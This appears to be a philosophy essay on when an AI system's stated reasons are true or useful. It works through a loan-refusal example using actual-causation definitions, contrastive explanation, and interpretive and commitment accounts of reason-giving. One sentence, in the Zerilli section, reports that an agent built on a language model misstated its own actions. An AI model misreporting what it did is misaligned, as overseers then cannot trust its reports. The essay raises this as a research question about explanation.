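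### Good for whom

Harding and colleagues, by contrast, make the listener central to what makes an explanation good, but they keep the listener out of its truth. In their account, "X because Y" is true exactly when Y is an actual cause of X, meaning that Y contributed to this particular outcome. All the contributing factors count equally. How good a true answer is depends on how much it helps the listener decide what to do:

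Goodness(m) = Σₐ π(a | m) · R(a) − Σₐ π₀(a) · R(a)

Here m is the answer and a is an action the listener could take. R(a) is how well the action would turn out in the actual situation. π(a | m) is the probability that the listener takes a after hearing m, and π₀(a) is the probability without any answer. An answer scores above zero if the listener does better with it than without it, and below zero if the listener does worse.

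On this view, the experts in Hanson's road death example each cite a different part of one causal story. The physician is presumably writing for police who must decide whether to open a criminal case, the barrister is addressing a jury, and the carriage-builder is talking to the engineers of the next model. If the physician had witnessed the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, she would be wrong to start describing the haemorrhages. So the audience matters more than the speaker's profession, and the experts' answers can all be true even if nobody wants to hear all of them.

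Often the speaker doesn't know what the listener has to decide. In that case, Harding and colleagues assume that the listener wants to know which factor to change in order to change the outcome. Suppose that one house in ten has a thatched roof and, independently, six in ten are in a drought. If a fire needs both, changing the roof changes the outcome in 60 per cent of cases and changing the weather does so in only 10 per cent, so the speaker should cite the thatch. If either is enough, changing the roof changes the outcome in 40 per cent of cases and changing the weather does so in 90 per cent, so the speaker should cite the drought. Psychologists have found that people choose causes in this pattern, citing the unusual factor when the outcome needs both and the common one when either is enough.

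An earlier definition, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, went further: a fact counts as an explanation only if the listener does not already know it. Harding and colleagues object that a neighbour may know that the burnt house had a thatched roof without knowing that thatch helps to cause fires. "Because it had a thatched roof" is then an excellent answer. The same applies to Ana, who knows she missed two payments but may not know that they counted against her.

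In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) propose a definition inspired by counterfactual explanations, which cite facts that would have changed the outcome had they been different. They argue that a good explanation must also take account of the listener's prior belief in each fact it could offer. They apply the definition to AI, particularly to why the outputs of language models are hard to explain well.

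A requirement like this would be hard to meet for a chatbot. Ana's lender has three facts to choose from and can guess which of them she knows. A chatbot's answer may depend on any part of a long prompt and on patterns from its training data, so whoever explains the answer would have to guess what a stranger believes about all of that.

### The question about Ben

Ana asks why the lender refused her and not Ben, and it replies that it refused her because she missed two payments. Harding and colleagues count this reply as true because the missed payments contributed to her refusal. The reply is still true if the fact to be explained is that the lender refused Ana and approved Ben. Without the missed payments, the lender would have approved Ana, and that fact would not have held.

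The problem must therefore be how useful the reply is. Suppose Ana is deciding whether to complain that the lender favoured Ben. If she complains, she gains 1 if the lender did favour him and loses 1 if the two incomes explain the difference. If she stays quiet, she gets 0. She thinks favouritism is 60 per cent likely, so she expects to gain 0.2 by complaining. In fact the incomes explain the difference, so she would lose 1.

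| Answer | What Ana does | Result | Goodness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | complains | −1 | |
| She missed two payments | complains | −1 | −1 − (−1) = 0 |
| She earns 40,000 and Ben earns 60,000 | stays quiet | 0 | 0 − (−1) = 1 |

The true but useless answer could even do harm. If Ana had thought favouritism only 40 per cent likely, she would not have complained. But after hearing about the missed payments, she might reason that a helpful lender would have mentioned income if income had made the difference, and so decide to complain.

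Schaffer's account of contrasts gives a different verdict. Roughly, P rather than Q caused X rather than Y if Y would have happened had Q happened instead of P. Here, Y is the lender refusing Ben and approving Ana. If the two applicants swap incomes, Ana scores 7 and Ben scores 3, and the decisions swap too. If they swap missed payments, nothing changes, because each has two. So "the lender refused Ana rather than Ben because she missed two payments" is false.

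That verdict on the full sentence seems right, and it counts against treating the contrast as just one more fact to explain. But the lender's actual reply doesn't mention Ben. If Carroll is right, the conversation can't make the reply a claim about him, so it is as true as it was when Ana first asked why she was refused. Ordinary speech doesn't settle whether the reply is still true. Ana could say "That can't be why, Ben missed two as well", which treats it as false, or just as naturally "True, but so did Ben".

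### What an auditor has to write down

An auditor checking the lender's stated reasons needs different records depending on which view is right.

| View | The missed-payments reply to the Ben question | Needed to judge its truth, besides the facts of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Van Fraassen | false or merely poor, depending on the kind of reason Ana wants | the contrast and the kind of reason |
| Woodward | false, if Schaffer's test is right about the contrast | the contrast |
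| Harding and colleagues | true but useless | nothing about the question |
| Carroll | true | nothing about the question |

If Woodward is right, a clerk only has to write "refused rather than approved" or "refused rather than Ben" beside each stated reason to record everything about the question that the auditor needs.

If Carroll or Harding and colleagues are right, the auditor can check the reply against the formula without knowing what Ana asked. But an audit of truth alone would be easy to pass. The lender could give every refused applicant the reply "because your score was below 6" without ever saying anything false. To catch that, the auditor needs to know what each applicant asked. To score the reply with the goodness formula, the auditor would also need a record of what Ana believed and what she was trying to decide, which few lenders keep.

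## The view that it is true when the stated factor made the difference

Harding and colleagues count a "because" statement as true when the factor it cites is an actual cause of the outcome. To apply that, an auditor needs a way to tell an actual cause from a fact that was merely in the file. Donald Davidson raised the same problem about people in his 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". Suppose the Chancellor who taxes sugary drinks to help her husband's company also wants to reduce child obesity, and knows the tax will do so. She then has a good reason to introduce the tax, but she doesn't introduce it for that reason.

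For Davidson, having a reason requires a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The Chancellor has both. They make the tax reasonable from her point of view, but they don't settle whether she acted on them. It must also be true, in Davidson's words, that "the agent performed the action because he had the reason" (quoted in Speaks 2004, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*). Davidson took this "because" to be causal, mainly because he saw no real alternative. Saying that a reason shows how an action fits into a pattern doesn't help, since the tax fits her concern about obesity and her husband's interests equally well.

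Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, thinks this argument fails because opponents such as Carl Ginet and Scott Sehon have since supplied alternatives. He instead defends the causal view by arguing that if reasons cause actions, it is easy to explain why people often do what they have reason to do, which would otherwise be a staggering coincidence. That is a good argument that reasons cause actions in general, but it doesn't establish which of the Chancellor's two reasons caused this action.

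### Changing one entry and running it again

If the stated reason has to be a cause, we can check it by changing the stated factor, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the action changes. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Ana's missed payments pass it, but the fact that she applied on a Tuesday does not.

Holding everything else fixed takes some care. If Ana had found a better-paid job two years ago, she might never have missed a payment, and the lender would have approved her. But her income would also have been higher, so this doesn't show which change mattered. Woodward's notion of an intervention rules out such cases. An intervention sets a factor from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it, and affects the outcome only through that factor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes how this notion replaced the idea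 of a free human action, which some earlier theories relied on. Ana's choice of job could be free and still not be an intervention on her missed payments, because it would also affect the lender's decision through her income.

A person's reasons are hard to change one at a time. Nobody can remove the Chancellor's concern for her husband's company and leave the rest of her mind as it was. A software tester, however, can edit one entry and run the program again, and researchers do much the same with the prompts of language models.

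### A cause that Ben doesn't share

The but-for test suits the question of why the lender refused Ana rather than approving her. For questions that compare two cases, the philosopher Peter Lipton proposed the difference condition in 1990, which says that to explain why P rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Ana's income of 40,000 meets this condition because it helped cause her refusal and Ben's file has no such entry. Her two missed payments don't meet it because Ben's file also shows two.

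David Lewis proposed a different condition: the answer to "Why P rather than Q?" should be a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, objects that this is too easy to meet when P and Q concern different people. If Smith and Jones both have syphilis and only Smith gets paresis, Smith's syphilis can't explain the difference. But it meets Lewis's condition, because it would not have given Jones paresis. Likewise, Ana's missed payments would not have been a cause of Ben's refusal, so Lewis would have to accept the lender's poor answer.

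Lipton thinks that people who ask about Jones are often really interested in Smith. They want to compare Smith with how he would have been without paresis, but they can't observe that, so they use Jones as a stand-in. An auditor of the lender doesn't need a stand-in, because the auditor can run the formula on Ana's own file with a different income.

He also says that his condition leaves open exactly what makes one event the counterpart of another, and what to cite when there are several differences. Two files from a real lender would nearly always differ in more than one entry.

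### Miller's definition

In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) turns Lipton's condition into a formal definition meant for AI systems. The definition uses a structural model, which is a set of variables with equations that define how some depend on others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value. For Ana's lender, the variables are the three entries, the score and the decision.

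Miller distinguishes "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is hypothetical, from "Why P here but Q there?", where both happened. The answer to a "rather than" question is built on a pair: the actual values of some variables, and other values they might have had. The pair must meet five conditions:

- The actual values are at least part of a cause of P.
- Q is false.
- In some hypothetical case, the other values are at least part of a cause of Q.
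- The actual values and the other values have nothing in common.
- No larger pair meets all of these conditions.

This defines a contrastive cause. For a contrastive explanation, Miller builds on Halpern and Pearl's requirement that an explanation tell the listener something new.

His example is a program that classifies arthropods. In its table, a bee has six legs, a stinger and four wings, and a fly has six legs, no stinger and two wings. The six legs are a cause of the answer "bee", since the program would not have given that answer for an animal with eight legs. But they don't explain why it answered "bee" rather than "fly", because a fly also has six legs. "Because it has four wings rather than two" does explain it. Someone could give this explanation without knowing what data the program had on legs or eyes, so answering a contrastive question well can require less knowledge than listing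 all the causes.

### An applicant with too many reasons

Miller's definition, like Lipton's condition, relies on a prior account of what a cause is. The but-for test is the simplest such account, but it gives the wrong answer for a third invented applicant, Cleo, who earns 20,000, has missed three payments and has been in her job for one year.

| Change to Cleo's file | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
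| None | 4 − 9 + 1 = −4 | refuse |
| No missed payments | 4 − 0 + 1 = 5 | refuse |
| Income of 60,000 | 12 − 9 + 1 = 4 | refuse |
| Both changes | 12 − 0 + 1 = 13 | approve |

Neither change alone gets Cleo the loan, so according to the but-for test, the lender refused her neither because of her missed payments nor because of her income. This can't be right, because Ana's file is better than Cleo's, yet under the test Ana has two reasons for her refusal and Cleo has none. Cleo's refusal was overdetermined, meaning that each of the two factors was enough on its own for the lender to refuse her.

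The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 that handles such cases. They revised it in 2005, in the journal version of *Causes and Explanations*. In outline, a factor is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The factor and the outcome both occurred.
- There is some setting of the other variables under which changing the factor changes the outcome. Under that setting, the outcome must still occur as long as the factor keeps its actual value.
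- The factor contains nothing superfluous. (Lighting a match and sneezing is not a cause of a fire, because lighting the match is enough.)

The tester can set Cleo's income to 60,000 and then vary the number of missed payments. With three missed payments she scores 4 and the lender refuses her, and with none she scores 13 and it approves her, so the missed payments are a cause. Her income is also a cause, because with no missed payments she scores 5 on her actual income and 13 on an income of 60,000.

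The 2005 revision dealt with a counterexample in which a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires his own gun. In fact, A loads B's gun, but B doesn't shoot and C does. The 2001 version counts A's loading as a cause of the death because it lets the tester imagine that B shot and C didn't. The 2005 version avoids this by requiring that the outcome still occur when the tester makes only some of the imagined changes.

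Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, went further. A tester may now hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. The second condition becomes:

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

Here M is the model, u is the background, φ is the outcome and X is the suspected cause. The formula means that φ would not have occurred if X had taken some other value x′ while the variables in W kept their actual values w. Cleo's missed payments now fail the test, because the tester can no longer raise her income to reveal their effect. Her income fails for the same reason. Changing both together reverses the decision, so the pair is the cause, and Halpern calls each member "part" of a cause. His example is a forest fire that a lightning strike and a dropped match were each enough to start.

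"Because she missed three payments" is therefore false of Cleo under the but-for test but true under the earlier definitions. The 2015 definition could support either verdict. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes as he defines them, and the statement is true if such parts count. Miller also accepts parts of causes, so "because she missed three payments rather than none" meets his conditions.

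The 2015 definition has the advantage of treating Ana and Cleo differently. Ana's missed payments and her income are each a cause, and changing either would have got her the loan. If the lender gives Cleo only one of the two reasons for refusing her, she may reasonably think that a clean record would have been enough to get the loan. Someone who wants to know what to change should be told both reasons.

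Halpern had other reasons for the change. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, and a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway. Under the earlier definitions, the antidote caused the man to survive, because it would have saved him if there had been poison. Under the 2015 definition, the antidote is only part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint. The same question arises when a chatbot has a safety filter but never produces anything harmful for it to block.

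### Two lenders that make the same decisions

Sometimes one sufficient factor acts before the other can. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's aim was also perfect, so the bottle would have shattered without her throw. All three versions of the definition still count her throw, and not his, as the cause, provided the model includes variables for whose rock hit the bottle. In the 2015 version, the tester holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and supposes that Suzy doesn't throw. The bottle then stays whole.

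A second lender could immediately refuse anyone with three or more missed payments and calculate a score only for everyone else. It would make the same decision as the first lender in all four rows of Cleo's table, but it would refuse Cleo before looking at her income. It would therefore be false that this lender refused her "because of her income", and true without qualification that it refused her "because she missed three payments".

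So an auditor who saw only the four decisions could not tell which stated reasons were true. The auditor would also need to know the order in which the software worked. The same could happen with two neural networks that gave the same answers.

### How far to change a factor

The table stops at an income of 60,000. With 70,000, Cleo would have scored 14 − 9 + 1 = 6, and the lender would have approved her even with three missed payments. A factor passes the but-for test if some other value of it would have changed the outcome, so her income passes once incomes above 60,000 are considered. Halpern proves that anything that passes is a cause under all three definitions. Under the 2015 definition, her income and missed payments together are then no longer a cause, because the missed payments are superfluous.

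If the model sets no limit on income, a high enough income would get any refused applicant approved, so "because of your income" is true of every refusal this lender makes. The same isn't true of missed payments, but only because an applicant can't have fewer than zero. Whether Ana's time in her job made the difference also depends on the alternative considered. "Because she has been there for only one year" is false if the alternative is two years and true if it is four, since four years would bring her score to 6.

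The simplest fix is to include the alternative in the stated reason, as in "because she earns 20,000 rather than 70,000". Another is to allow only reasonably normal alternatives. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) added a theory of defaults to the definition for a related purpose. A later version, written with Christopher Hitchcock, requires the imagined case to be at least as normal as the actual one. This would probably exclude a salary several times the applicant's own, but somebody still has to decide what is normal for people who apply for loans.

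The choice of variables also affects what counts as a cause. I have treated Cleo's one year in her job as part of the background, and in Halpern and Pearl's framework nothing in the background can be a cause. If that number can vary, a clean record and a second year would bring her to exactly 6, so her missed payments and her one year in the job together also form a cause. Adding variables can also change the verdict. Suppose the software first assigns one of three codes, for "payments alone", "income alone" or "both", and then refuses anyone who has a code. Cleo's code is "both". If a tester holds the other two codes at "off" and removes her missed payments, no code applies and the lender approves her. The same test works for her income, so each factor is now a cause by itself, even on the 2015 definition.

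Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence on a model as a strength because it focuses debate on which model better represents what people want to know. That seems fair for a lender whose software assigns codes, because the software already contains the variables. It is less reassuring for a network like SmartCredit, where an auditor would have to decide what to treat as a variable before finding any causes.

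Absences, or things that didn't happen, are also a problem for the test. In *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012) discuss milk that went off because Clover forgot to put it back in the fridge. The milk would also have stayed fresh if the Queen had put it back, but nobody would say it went off because she didn't. Likewise, Ana would have got her loan if a burglar had broken in and edited her record, but the lack of a burglar doesn't explain why she was refused. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock argue that the contrast in the question determines which absences are explanatory, although Lipton's condition needs adjusting to allow for absences at all.

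### Causes that work in the wrong way

Even a factor that made the difference may not have been the agent's reason. In a 1973 paper, Davidson described a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he realises he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused him to let go, and he would have held on without them, but they were not his reason for letting go. As Brewer explains it, the fact that they gave him a reason to let go played no causal part. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

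A language model could produce a similar case. Suppose a user pastes in a long timetable, with a note near the top saying the later train often runs late. The note makes the text slightly too long, so the software cuts off the end, which lists the later train. The model recommends the earlier train, the only one still listed, and says "because the later one often runs late". If the user deletes the note, the whole timetable fits and the model recommends the later train. The stated factor passes the but-for test, though only because the note took up space.

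In this case, the note about the delays explains the recommendation, but the delays were not a consideration on which the model acted. A tester could check for this by replacing the note with an equally long one about the buffet car. If the new note had the same effect, the delays were irrelevant. If it didn't, the tester would know that the content of the note mattered, but not yet that the model treated the delays as a reason against the later train.

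Davidson's answer was that the reason must cause the action "in the right way". Speaks describes a more ambitious reply, that the agent must keep guiding a simple movement while making it, and that more complex actions must happen according to the agent's plan. The climber's slipping grip fails this requirement. But Davidson had criticised his opponents for failing to explain their "because", and Speaks asks whether Davidson's own answer leaves his just as unexplained. I think it does, unless someone can say what the right way is without mentioning reasons again.

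### Which pixels made it a cat

Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, apply the 2015 definition to neural networks that label pictures. The pixels and the label are all variables, and the label depends on all the pixels. They distinguish an explanation from a cause. A set of pixel values explains the label "cat" if fixing those values guarantees the label in every case under consideration. At least one of the values must also be part of an actual cause, and none may be unnecessary.

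When an AI labels a picture as a cat, the label usually has several explanations. The ears and nose may be enough for it, or the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur. Chockler and Halpern think each of these explanations is acceptable. They criticise an earlier adaptation of the definition, by Mothilal and colleagues, which accepts only all of these features together. The same problem arises in an election where three people are free to vote and one vote is enough to win. Under the earlier adaptation, only all three votes together explain the candidate's win.

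Cleo's file is like the picture of the cat. If the only possible incomes are 20,000 and 60,000, three missed payments guarantee a refusal, so they explain hers. Her income of 20,000 also explains it, since the lender would refuse her on that income even with a clean record. This seems a better verdict than the earlier ones, because the lender can truthfully give either reason, while the two together still count as the cause.

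In Ana's case, by contrast, the two missed payments are a cause of her refusal but don't guarantee it, as Ben's approval shows. Chockler and Halpern grade partial explanations with two numbers. The first is how often the factor is part of a cause when the factor and the outcome are both present, and the second is how often fixing the factor guarantees the outcome. If incomes of 40,000 and 60,000 are equally likely, Ana's missed payments score 1 on the first and 1/2 on the second. Only her missed payments and her income together score 1 on both. So when Ana objects that Ben missed two payments as well, she is pointing out that the lender's reason was not sufficient.

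These grades depend on which cases the tester considers. Brain tumours, for example, are so rare that nearly every scan is labelled "no tumour", whatever value a given pixel has. A single pixel can therefore get a high grade as an explanation of that label, even though it is no reason to think the patient is healthy. Chockler and Halpern suggest using only scans of patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and requiring grades very close to 1. An explanation would then have to include pixels from all the likely tumour sites. They reported in 2024 that no existing tool could explain the absence of something in this way. Exact explanations take too long to compute, so the tools rank the pixels and build an approximate explanation starting with the highest-ranked ones, but there is no obvious way to rank pixels when explaining why a scan shows no tumour.

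Their model also represents everything between the pixels and the label as one equation, so two networks that always gave the same labels would get the same explanations, even if they differed inside as much as the two lenders that refused Cleo.

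## The views that a stated reason interprets or commits and does not report a cause

Some philosophers hold that giving an agent's reason means interpreting its behaviour, and that the right reason is the one that makes sense of that behaviour as the actions of an agent with aims. They would accept the same explanations for two networks that behave alike but work differently inside. Others hold that a speaker who gives a reason makes a commitment, and that listeners judge it by whether the speaker stands by it. On either view, "it did X because Y" can be a good answer even if Y isn't a cause of X.

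### Treating a network as an agent

The interpretive view owes a lot to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the design stance, we use how its parts should work. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and ask what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. Someone who assumes that the computer knows the rules and wants to win can rank the legal moves and expect it to play one of the best few, without reading any code.

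In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) applies this to networks that make decisions about people. He argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified, even if it leaves out most of the computation. When a council bans tall buildings, people want to know the two or three considerations that influenced the majority, not what a scan of the councillors' brains would show. The same kind of explanation should be enough for a machine that does a council's job, unless there is a special reason to ask for more.

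He also defends these explanations on the grounds that they are short enough to understand and let people predict what the system will do with new inputs. Prediction tests the explanation, because if the cited factors were really at work, they should produce the same outcome again. But prediction isn't enough by itself, since someone could predict a network perfectly by running a copy of it and still not understand why it does what it does.

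One of Zerilli's examples is a network that takes in 80 facts about a prisoner and estimates the risk of reoffending. The facts and the generalisations the network learned in training play the role of beliefs. Suppose it learned to rate people as high-risk only if their offence is above 8 on a ten-point scale and they are over 21. Anyone who knows this can predict that it will rate an 18-year-old with an offence of 7 as low-risk. Zerilli thinks real tools can be nearly as simple to predict, and cites a study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid. They found that a person's age and number of previous convictions predict reoffending about as accurately as an American risk tool that used 137 variables, but this doesn't show that the same two facts predict the tool's scores.

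The network's "desire" is just to assign a risk score, which Zerilli admits is trivial. He claims that something plays the same part in interpreting a network as a belief does in interpreting a person, not that networks literally have beliefs and desires. He thinks it doesn't matter here whether a separate inner state corresponds to it.

Zerilli's clearest case is a network meant to tell wolves from huskies. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues examined it with LIME, a method that varies the input and fits a simpler model to the network's outputs around a single case. They found that the network relied on snow in the background. Zerilli puts this as "I believe that snow in an image indicates a wolf". Anyone who knows what a wolf is can reject that reason without learning anything more about the network.

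### How well an interpretation fits

An interpretation can still be wrong, because it can predict badly. Suppose an auditor has seen only the lender's decisions on Ana and Ben. One interpretation is that the lender is wary of low incomes and refuses anyone who earns less than 50,000. Another is that it is wary of missed payments unless the applicant earns well, and refuses anyone who has missed two or more payments and earns less than 60,000. Both interpretations fit the two decisions, so the auditor tests the lender on three more applicants, all with one year in their jobs.

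| Income | Missed payments | Lender's decision | "Wary of low incomes" | "Wary of missed payments unless income is high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 (Ana) | 2 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 60,000 (Ben) | 2 | approve | approve | approve |
| 40,000 | 0 | approve | refuse | approve |
| 40,000 | 1 | approve | refuse | approve |
| 60,000 | 3 | refuse | approve | approve |

The first interpretation is right about two of the five applicants, and the second is right about four. The second is better, and on the interpretive view this is because of the pattern across all five applicants, not anything that happened when the software processed Ana's file.

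This raises a problem when two reasons fit equally well, as with the Chancellor in Davidson's argument. Zerilli discusses a similar case, in which a model has no input for race but uses age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. An explanation that cited race might predict the model's scores accurately. Zerilli calls that explanation valuable but "in some measure misleading". It is hard to see why it would be misleading if fit were all that mattered. He seems to want the explanation to cite what the model used as well as fit its scores.

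Zerilli accepts that a deeper explanation is needed when the interpretation doesn't predict reliably, or when engineers have to repair a malfunction. He also thinks we should expect to see the full workings of a system so simple that its output hardly counts as a decision. Ana's lender is probably an example.

The hardest situation is when people know the system's reason but can't tell whether it is good. One system found that patients with asthma were more likely to recover from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat them more aggressively. A doctor who didn't know this might send them home. Some correlations have no known explanation, so a reviewer can't tell whether to trust a decision based on them.

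He also assumes that a machine's reasons are at least as good a guide to its behaviour as a person's reasons are to theirs, partly because the machine isn't sophisticated enough to deceive anyone. That assumption is fair for the classifiers he was writing about, but much less safe for agents built on language models, since OpenAI has reported that one such agent misstated its own actions.

### Herbert and the hiring system

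Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the point of getting a system's reasons is to make sure somebody is responsible for what follows. In their example, a personnel manager named Herbert makes the final decision on job applicants after a system has ranked them. Herbert puts April, a Black woman, in his top three because of her grades from Yale, her work experience and her languages, but the system leaves her out of its top three. The system might be biased against Black women, or it might have detected that people with exactly her strengths soon leave for better jobs.

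Herbert can't tell which, so his choice is arbitrary whether he follows the system or overrules it. If the system is biased and he follows it, he discriminates against April without being in a position to know it. Baum and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for an action only under descriptions they are in a position to know. On that view, Herbert is responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her, and perhaps nobody is responsible for the discrimination. If he had the system's reasons, he could weigh them against his own.

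They argue that a counterfactual would be less useful to him. Suppose the system would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed Yale to admit her. It may have counted the bribe as evidence against April's character, or it may only have stopped counting Yale in her favour. Herbert agrees with only one of these, and he can't tell from the counterfactual which one the system did. This is a gap in the but-for test, which can show that a factor mattered but not how it counted.

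Baum and colleagues use a system's "motivating reason" to mean information that played a certain role in producing the output, whether or not the system was aware of it. An explanation has to cite information that contributed, not confabulations. This makes the system's stated reason true or false in much the same way as a causal claim. But they accept that some networks may have no reasoning process to find. They would interpret the behaviour of those networks from outside, using a simpler model that gives similar recommendations for similar applicants.

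That fallback may not give Herbert what he needs. The simpler model might reproduce the ranking from April's work experience when the system had used her postcode. Herbert would then have an interpretation that fits the ranking but would still be discriminating without knowing it.

### Graff's reply

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues against Zerilli and against Baum and colleagues. There are two main families of views about what it means to explain an action by the agent's reasons, and Graff thinks neither applies to the methods people use to explain opaque models.

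In the first family of views, a reason explanation cites causes or dispositions of the agent. Graff objects that it is unclear how such states in an opaque model could ground the normative attitudes that motivating reasons involve, such as taking something to favour an action. Snow in a picture makes the network more likely to output "wolf", just as a weight makes one side of a balance go down, but the balance doesn't take the weight to favour anything. Baum and colleagues avoid this objection by not requiring awareness, but this makes it hard to distinguish a motivating reason from any other input that affects the output.

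In the second family, a reason explanation shows the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Graff argues that whoever gives one must be able to accurately answer further normative why-questions about the decision-maker, who must also have concerns and beliefs that we can recognise. If a park ranger calls an animal a wolf because of the snow, we can ask why snow seemed relevant, and perhaps learn that wolves come down to the valley in winter. For the network, the only answer is that most of the wolf pictures in its training data had snow in them. That explains how the network came to respond to snow, but not why it treated snow as evidence, because there is no sign that it did.

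Graff concludes that causal explanations are a better model for these methods, and that talk of reasons could lead users to rely on them too much. This seems right about image classifiers, but it does less to weaken Zerilli's practical point, since people can dismiss snow as grounds for "wolf" whether they call it a reason or a cause.

Language models are harder to classify. A chatbot will answer as many further why-questions as a user asks, and it will mention concerns that anyone would recognise. But Graff requires the answers to be accurate, and a model can answer fluently without being accurate about itself. So even on the interpretive reading, a model's stated reason can be right or wrong, depending on whether its behaviour fits the concerns it mentions, including when it hasn't been asked about them.

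### Giving a reason as taking on a commitment

The second view owes most to the philosopher Robert Brandom, who set it out in *Making It Explicit* (1994). Brandom describes conversation in terms of commitments and entitlements. People who commit themselves to a statement accept whatever follows from it and must defend it if challenged. Those entitled to a statement can use it as a premise without objection. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad uses this account to ask whether a chatbot that explains itself is giving reasons at all. Speakers can lose their entitlement when their commitments turn out to be incompatible, and they are then bound by how they repair or withdraw what they said.

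Suppose the lender tells Ana, "We refused you because two missed payments are too many." Ana replies that Ben was approved and had also missed two. The lender can withdraw its reason or repair it by saying that two are too many for someone who earns 40,000, which works because Ben earns 60,000. If the lender ignores her objection and sends the same letter to the next applicant, it has failed by this view's standards, even if every letter cites a factor its formula uses.

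In *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*, Khalifa builds a theory of explanation on these ideas and on research in social psychology. Psychologists use "account" for what people say to protect their standing when someone questions their conduct. When a roommate complains that a man left the dishes dirty, the roommate is treating him as responsible for something he was not entitled to do. The man can reply in four ways, and so can the lender when Ana complains about Ben.

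| Reply | Accepts responsibility? | Claims to be entitled? | What the lender might say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession | yes | no | "We should have treated you both alike." |
| Excuse | no | no | "Our supplier set the formula without telling us." |
| Justification | yes | yes | "Ben earns more, and income counts." |
| Refusal | no | yes | "We don't have to answer that." |

Khalifa argues that scientific explanations work the same way. Copernicus's critics objected that if the Earth moved, the stars should appear to shift, and they didn't. Copernicus answered that the stars only appeared to be fixed, because they were much further away than people had assumed. He gave up a stronger claim and defended a weaker one. The man with the dishes might do the same by saying he had agreed to wash only his own.

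One worry is that a smooth talker could restore his standing with a false story. Psychologists call an account adequate if the person who complained accepts it, and people often accept false accounts. Khalifa also requires a successful explanation to conform to the norms of inference in a well-functioning community of inquirers. As in van Fraassen's theory, the topic must be true and the foil false. So it is still a matter of fact whether the lender refused Ana and approved Ben, and whether Ben earns more. Whether the lender has met its commitment is a separate question, which Ana can partly answer by watching how it treats the next applicant.

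### Mary's reason for going to London

In *Reasons and 'because'*, Freitag (2024) gives a different argument that people who state their reasons are not reporting an explanation. When Mary says, "I go to London because John is there," Freitag thinks she expresses an intention to go and a belief that John is there, and uses "because" to express that the intention is based on the belief. Many philosophers take her to be asserting that John's presence explains or justifies her trip, but Freitag thinks she asserts no such connection.

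His evidence is what Mary does when she finds out she was wrong. Suppose that, after a lecture on the brain, she says she is going to London because certain neurons fired. If she learns that they didn't fire, she drops the explanation and can look for another, but she still intends to go. Now suppose she says she is going because John is there, and learns that the friend who saw him in Piccadilly had really seen his double. She gives up the trip instead of looking for another explanation of it. She could also say "probably" about the neurons, but it would be strange for her to say, "Probably I'm going to London because John is there."

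Freitag agrees that when someone other than Mary says, "Mary goes to London because John is there," this is an assertion and can be false. But he denies that it states her reason. John might have lured her to London by telling her that Joan was there. His being in London would then explain her trip, even though she didn't know he was there.

A bank's letter about its software is clearly an assertion of this kind. Freitag also treats first-person statements in the past tense as explanations, as well as statements by people who look at their own present conduct from outside and wonder why they are doing it. So even on his view, a chatbot's statement "I recommended the earlier train because the later one often runs late" can be false, although the first person may make it look more like Mary's reasons. Since users mostly ask for reasons after they have the answer, his argument exempts few of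 a chatbot's self-explanations from being true or false.

It could exempt "Take the earlier train, because the later one often runs late", if the model gives the reason as part of its advice. Even then, the claim that the later train often runs late is true or false. Freitag also assumes that his speakers are sincere, so that Mary has the belief and her intention rests on it. These are the points in dispute for a language model.

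### Whether a language model can be held to its reasons

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models can't have commitments at all. In Keshet's account, commitment requires states that are about something for the system itself, not just for its interpreters. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and a thermometer that shows the wrong number has malfunctioned, not made a mistake. Commitment also requires being able to take an action as one's own. Someone who breaks a promise can recognise that she has broken it, and can own up to that or repudiate the promise.

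Keshet finds neither of these in a language model. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software picks one, often at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, but Keshet denies that this variation is choice. A model might say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, without any capacity to reconcile the two. Keshet argues that written reasoning doesn't change this, because a model that compares several lines of argument still selects among them by likelihood or some outside score.

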